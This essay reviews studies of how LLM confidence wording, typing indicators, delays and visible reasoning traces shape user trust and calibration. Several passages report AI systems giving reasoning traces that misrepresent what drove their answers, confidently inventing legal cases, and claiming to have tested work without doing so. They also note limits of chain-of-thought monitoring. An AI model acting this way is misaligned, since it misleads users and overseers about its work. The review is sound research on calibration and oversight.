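Even a model with good internal information has to convey it to the user. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information fails to reach users. In the study, 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

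When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities on the same kinds of question. These figures correspond to a d' of roughly 0.3 or 0.4 for people and 1 for the models. People also generally overestimated how often the models were right. These models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current chatbots, but the method would work equally well with them.

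In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, beginning with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates followed the wording closely. They also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help people separate right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of confidence). If a chatbot says "I'm not sure" and then gives a long, fluent explanation, the length may therefore offset some of the warning.

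The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the cases in which the two matched by chance, such as a low-confidence phrase on an answer with low internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that people can use stated doubt when it is informative.

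However, it did not improve people's own answers. The multiple-choice questions were too hard for most participants, who agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Recognising that an answer is doubtful only helps people who can act on it, for example by looking the answer up, asking an expert or putting off the decision.

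### Doubt in the wrong places

Kim and colleagues' results allow an estimate of how much harm misplaced doubt would do with a more accurate AI. Their AI was right half the time. In the impersonal group, people made the correct choice for about 64% of the answers without doubt and 66% of those with it, so random doubt was harmless. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, these figures would be 89% and 80%. The figure with doubt would be lower because most of the doubt would fall on right answers, and people would reject more of them.

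Expressing doubt does even more harm if the doubt tends to appear with right answers. Imagine a chatbot that hedges on medical questions, which it usually gets right, because its developer trained it to be careful there, but invents legal cases in a tone of complete certainty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evaluations that found such confident inventions. Suppose the chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and expresses doubt about 24 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones. A user who checks only those 26 doubtful answers will find 2 errors, fewer than the 5 or so they would find by checking 26 answers at random.

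A confident tone can also lead people to skip checks they would otherwise make. One participant in Kim and colleagues' experiment assumed that the AI was usually correct if it seemed confident. On average, though, people who saw the AI express doubt about some answers did not accept more of the wrong answers it gave without doubt than the group that never saw it express any. The danger may be greater when people have used a chatbot for months and learned to rely on its expressions of doubt.

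Warren and colleagues found that a wrong answer given with high confidence reduced trust more than the error alone would be expected to, and they suggest that chatbots should err on the side of caution. That makes sense where errors are serious and checking is easy. But a chatbot can't become more informative just by hedging more. If it says "I'm not sure" about nearly everything, its users must either check nearly everything or learn to ignore the phrase, even when it is a real warning.

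## "Thinking" indicators and visible reasoning

While the pharmacist waits for the chatbot's answer about the two drugs, the screen might show three pulsing dots, the word "Thinking", a few lines about what the chatbot is considering, or a list of the databases it has searched. All of these are status displays, and most are also human-like cues, because people pause, type and think aloud. They appear before the answer, so they could help the pharmacist decide how carefully to check it, but only if the software connects them to something relevant to that decision.

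### What drives the display

Typing dots and "thinking" labels usually appear from when the user sends a message until the first words of the answer arrive. They show that the software is still working.

Some delays are artificial. In *Faster is Not Always Better*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues delayed a chatbot's replies, calculating each delay from the complexity of the reply and of the previous message. A user could learn from the delay that a complicated reply was coming, but not whether it would be right.

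Some reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, show users the full reasoning trace. R1's traces often run to pages even for simple problems. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what seems to be a summary. A second model can write the summary, as GPT-4o-mini did for R1's traces in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as search engines, can also show a log of their actions and the results, including whether a search returned a page. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these entries from a reasoning trace because they refer to events outside the model.

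| Display | What usually drives it | What it can tell the user about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typing dots or "thinking" label | A request that is still running | Only that an answer should be coming |
| Artificial delay | A timer, sometimes set by the reply's complexity | At most, that the reply is complicated |
| Full reasoning trace | The model, as it works towards an answer | Steps and assumptions that the user may be able to check |
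| Summary of the trace | Often a second model | Some of those steps |
| Agent's progress log | The agent's actions and their results | Which sources it opened and which tests failed |

### Typing, waiting and the labor illusion

Gnewuch and colleagues found that adding artificial delays made their chatbot seem more human and left people more satisfied with the conversation. In *The Chatbot is typing*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues found that graphical typing indicators gave people a stronger sense of social presence, but only if they were new to chatbots. Neither experiment tested whether people relied on the chatbot at the right times. Speed seems to affect how human people find a chatbot, since 22.5% of people in the first of the ten-country experiments mentioned it when explaining their impressions.

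Designers can also make typing look human. *Beyond Words* (2024) describes a chatbot that hesitates and edits its own messages as it types. The hesitation would be a state-carrying cue if it came where the model was unsure of its next words, but decorative if it were added only for effect.

Waiting can also make an answer seem better. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used GPT-4o for writing or advice, and its answers began after about 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People rated the answers as more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds (6.09 and 6.11 out of 7) than after 2 (5.76), although the same model produced all of them. They also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

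Neither trust in the information nor the number of requests people made differed significantly with the delay. Tan and colleagues measured perceived quality and trust, not whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, and tasks such as inventing a slogan had no right answer.

Older experiments show why people might value a machine that appears to work hard. For *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) built a simulated travel website. While people waited for flight search results, some saw only a progress bar, and others also saw a changing list of the airline sites being searched and the fares found so far. The results were identical, but people who saw the list valued the service more (5.36 against 4.96 out of 7).

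In a second experiment, 118 people compared a site that gave instant results with one that made them wait. When the slower site showed the running list, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%.

Buell and Norton call this the labor illusion. They argue that people who see a company's website working for them feel grateful and so rate the service more highly. Information about the amount of work did not have the same effect on its own. In a third experiment, some people saw a list of about 100 sites before a 30-second wait with a progress bar. They thought the service had searched about 53 sites, while people who watched the running list thought it had searched 28. But those who watched the running list still rated the service more highly (5.13 against 4.49).

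In a fourth experiment, with 116 people, the service searched either 3 sites or 36 and told people how many. The number was useful to know, because a search of 3 sites could easily miss a cheaper flight. The running list again raised ratings, but the number of sites searched had no significant effect on them.

Showing the search can make people value a service less when the result is poor. People using a simulated dating website rated the service 2.47 after watching a 15-second search that ended with an unattractive photograph, compared with 3.24 when the same match appeared instantly.

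This limit may not protect the pharmacist. People could see at a glance that they disliked the photograph, but a wrong answer about two drugs can look just like a right one, so the visible effort might keep raising the answer's apparent value. These experiments measured perceived value and preference, so they can't show how often people would accept a wrong answer.

### What displayed reasoning does to trust and agreement

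Text in a "thinking" pane can change people's opinion of a chatbot even when it plays no part in producing the answer. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people asked a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. Before the advice appeared, two groups saw a pane for five seconds with a sentence or two about the chatbot's aims, emphasising emotional support for one group and expertise for the other. GPT-4o wrote these sentences from a separate prompt, and the prompt for the advice was the same in every group.

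The sentences about expertise raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. The sentences about emotional support made the chatbot seem warmer. One participant felt the "thoughts" confirmed that the information came from sources the chatbot considered reliable, but the researchers had only instructed the model to highlight reliable knowledge and expert guidance.

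Only one of the four questions in the combined score was about trust. The groups with the pane also waited five seconds longer, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a wait alone can make advice seem more thoughtful. Cox and colleagues measured perceived quality and trust, but not acceptance of right and wrong advice.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 participants predicted whether each of 40 job candidates would be hired, and earned money for correct predictions. They made an initial prediction, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. For the first 20 candidates, both the participant and the AI had scores for education and experience. For the other 20, the participant also had a personality score, and knew that the AI didn't have it.

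One group saw a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". A second saw a brief version of the AI's reasoning with one line of argument, and a third saw an extensive version that added two more.

| | Spinner only | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participant knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
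| Gain in accuracy from the personality score | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

Displayed reasoning made people agree with the AI more, and the effect was larger when they had good reason to overrule it. Everyone had seen some sign that the AI was "thinking", so the label alone can't explain the difference in agreement. The length of the reasoning had little effect.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made people overtrust the AI and neglect their own knowledge. The agreement figures support this better than the accuracy gains do. In the first half, the AI was designed to be more accurate than the participants, so following it more often made them slightly more accurate. People who saw reasoning therefore started from a higher baseline and had less to gain from the personality score.

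The results include agreement and overall accuracy, but not how often people accepted right recommendations and how often they accepted wrong ones, so the change may only have been a shift in response bias.

Palod and colleagues counted acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. People who saw a summary accepted about 65% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones, for a d' of about 0.3. They told right answers from wrong ones better than people who saw no explanation, but worse than people who saw a full trace. The groups were small, so chance could explain this ranking, but there is no sign that the summaries companies prefer work better than full traces.

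Their figures also suggest that people read too much into how good a trace looks. People accepted the AI's answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached it, and 36% of the time when they didn't. The published rates imply that about 55% of the answers with "helpful" traces were right, compared with about 44% of the others. A helpful-looking trace was therefore only a weak sign that an answer was right, and acceptance varied with it much more than accuracy did. People rated the trace after judging the answer, however, so part of the gap in acceptance may come from people calling a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

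### Can people find the flaws?

A trace could still improve calibration if people noticed its mistakes. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* by planting mistakes in some traces. Each of their 800 participants saw one picture with a short scenario, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. The researchers either left the reasoning intact or altered it by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

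| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed errors on the page much more easily than missing steps. If we count a report of a planted error as a hit and a report of an error in intact reasoning as a false alarm, d' is about 0.7 for missing steps and 1.4 to 1.5 for the other two types of error. A confident tone made people less likely to report an error but did not change their agreement or trust.

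Park and colleagues stress that trust rose with agreement with the verdict (r = .82) and that many people trusted flawed reasoning. But average trust was lowest for the flaws that people noticed most, which is a sign of some calibration. The findings have limited application to ordinary use because the question about errors probably made people look harder than they normally would, and because moral verdicts are difficult to score as right or wrong. The main results cover error detection, agreement and trust, and they combine verdicts that matched the reference answer with verdicts that didn't.

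Missing steps were also the most common flaw the researchers found in unedited reasoning from six models. Because a summary leaves out steps on purpose, a reader can't easily tell whether a gap is in the original reasoning or only in the summary.

The layout of visible reasoning also affects how well people judge it, and they don't necessarily prefer the layout that helps them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with errors planted in some of it. People preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at noticing and locating errors in plain step-by-step text. With the preferred formats, they also flagged sound reasoning as wrong more often, and they reported high trust and little willingness to check.

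Lim and colleagues distinguished sound reasoning from flawed reasoning, as a test of calibration should. But they mainly asked people to assess the reasoning, so the experiment is less informative about when people would accept a wrong answer.

Long traces are hard to read. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found them repetitive and badly organised, and had trouble following arguments with repeated corrections. Several checked steps with a web search or against their own knowledge. One wanted a tool that would review each step and flag possible errors.

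### Is it "thinking"?

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that calling this text "thinking" gives people false confidence in the answer. Their argument begins with training, in which a reasoning model generates a trace and an answer, and separate software checks the answer. This training makes right answers more likely, but it typically doesn't reward the trace for being correct.

They also object to treating phrases such as "aha" and "wait a minute" as signs of insight or doubt. When a person says "aha", something has usually just changed in their mind, but when a model generates it, they argue, the only difference at the next step is that the text now contains the word. The readability of a trace is also partly a design choice. DeepSeek, for example, gave R1 extra training to stop its traces from mixing English and Chinese.

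Other researchers see the text as useful evidence. Chen and colleagues point out that it includes self-checks, which can reveal inconsistency and uncertainty, and that its purpose is to improve the answer, not to persuade anyone. Lim and colleagues cite Bogdan and colleagues (2025), who found that a few steps, such as those that set up a plan, disproportionately influenced the final answer. Some safety researchers want to monitor the text for signs of dangerous behaviour. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) calls it unwise to depend on such monitoring in safety-critical settings until there is more than circumstantial evidence that the text corresponds to the model's internal computations.

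The two sides disagree less than it may seem. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that generating the text helps models reach right answers, and they don't object to research on how it does so. They dispute the further claim that a user can read the text as an account of how the model reached its answer. A sentence in the trace can influence the answer without accurately describing what determined it.

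Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Suppose the pharmacist adds, "My manager thinks these drugs are safe together", and this changes the chatbot's answer from "no" to "yes". A trace that contains only chemistry would be unfaithful because it omits the manager's opinion.

Lim and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, who found that models' step-by-step explanations can misrepresent the factors behind their predictions. A 2025 study by a major AI developer found that reasoning models' answers are not always faithful to their traces. Palod and colleagues cite experiments, including *Beyond Semantics*, in which models could answer correctly even when their traces didn't make sense. Users therefore can't assume that a trace is faithful, though these findings don't show that every trace is misleading.

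The pharmacist's calibration, however, depends less on faithfulness than on whether the flaws they can detect appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. If the trace contains a wrong dose limit, the pharmacist can look up the limit and find the mistake, whether or not that line determined the answer. And a perfectly faithful trace could record a bad argument that the pharmacist can't judge. Palod and colleagues cite evidence that a trace's correctness is only loosely related to the answer's, which suggests that even careful readers would miss many errors and raise some false alarms.

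### Which lines could reveal an error

Suppose the chatbot works as an agent, and its log contains these four lines:

- Thinking carefully about your question
- Searched 12 sources
- No entry found for the second drug
- Dose calculation failed its check

The first line only signals effort. The second could help if the number of sources varied and searches that found few sources led to more errors, but not if it appears with nearly every answer. The last two point to particular weaknesses, which the pharmacist can act on by looking up the second drug or redoing the calculation.

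Even an informative log line can be absent for most errors. If "no entry found" appeared with only 8 of 20 wrong answers, a pharmacist who relied on it to catch errors would miss the other 12, so its absence doesn't prove that an answer is right.

Some evidence supports this distinction. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were provided or when the explanation contained inconsistencies, which a reader can spot without knowing the right answer. But the experiment tested explanations that came with answers, not the logs that agents show while they work.

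How reliable a log line is also depends on its source. "Test failed" records an event if the software writes it when a test program returns an error, but a language model's statement that "I have tested this carefully" may be no more reliable than the rest of its text. Designers could make the difference visible by taking log entries directly from the tools and keeping the model's commentary separate. They could also put failures at the top, since an agent may take hundreds of steps and few users will read them all.

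Few studies separate displayed lines that can reveal errors from those that only signal effort. Most experiments on displayed reasoning compared a whole text with no text, or one format with another, and the older experiments on visible work had no wrong answers to catch. A direct test would give all participants the same agent's answers. One group would see a spinner, a second would see a log of completed steps with the failures removed, and a third would see the same log with the failures included. If visible effort only raises trust, the second group should accept more right answers and more wrong ones than the first. If the failures are informative and people understand them, the third group should accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones.
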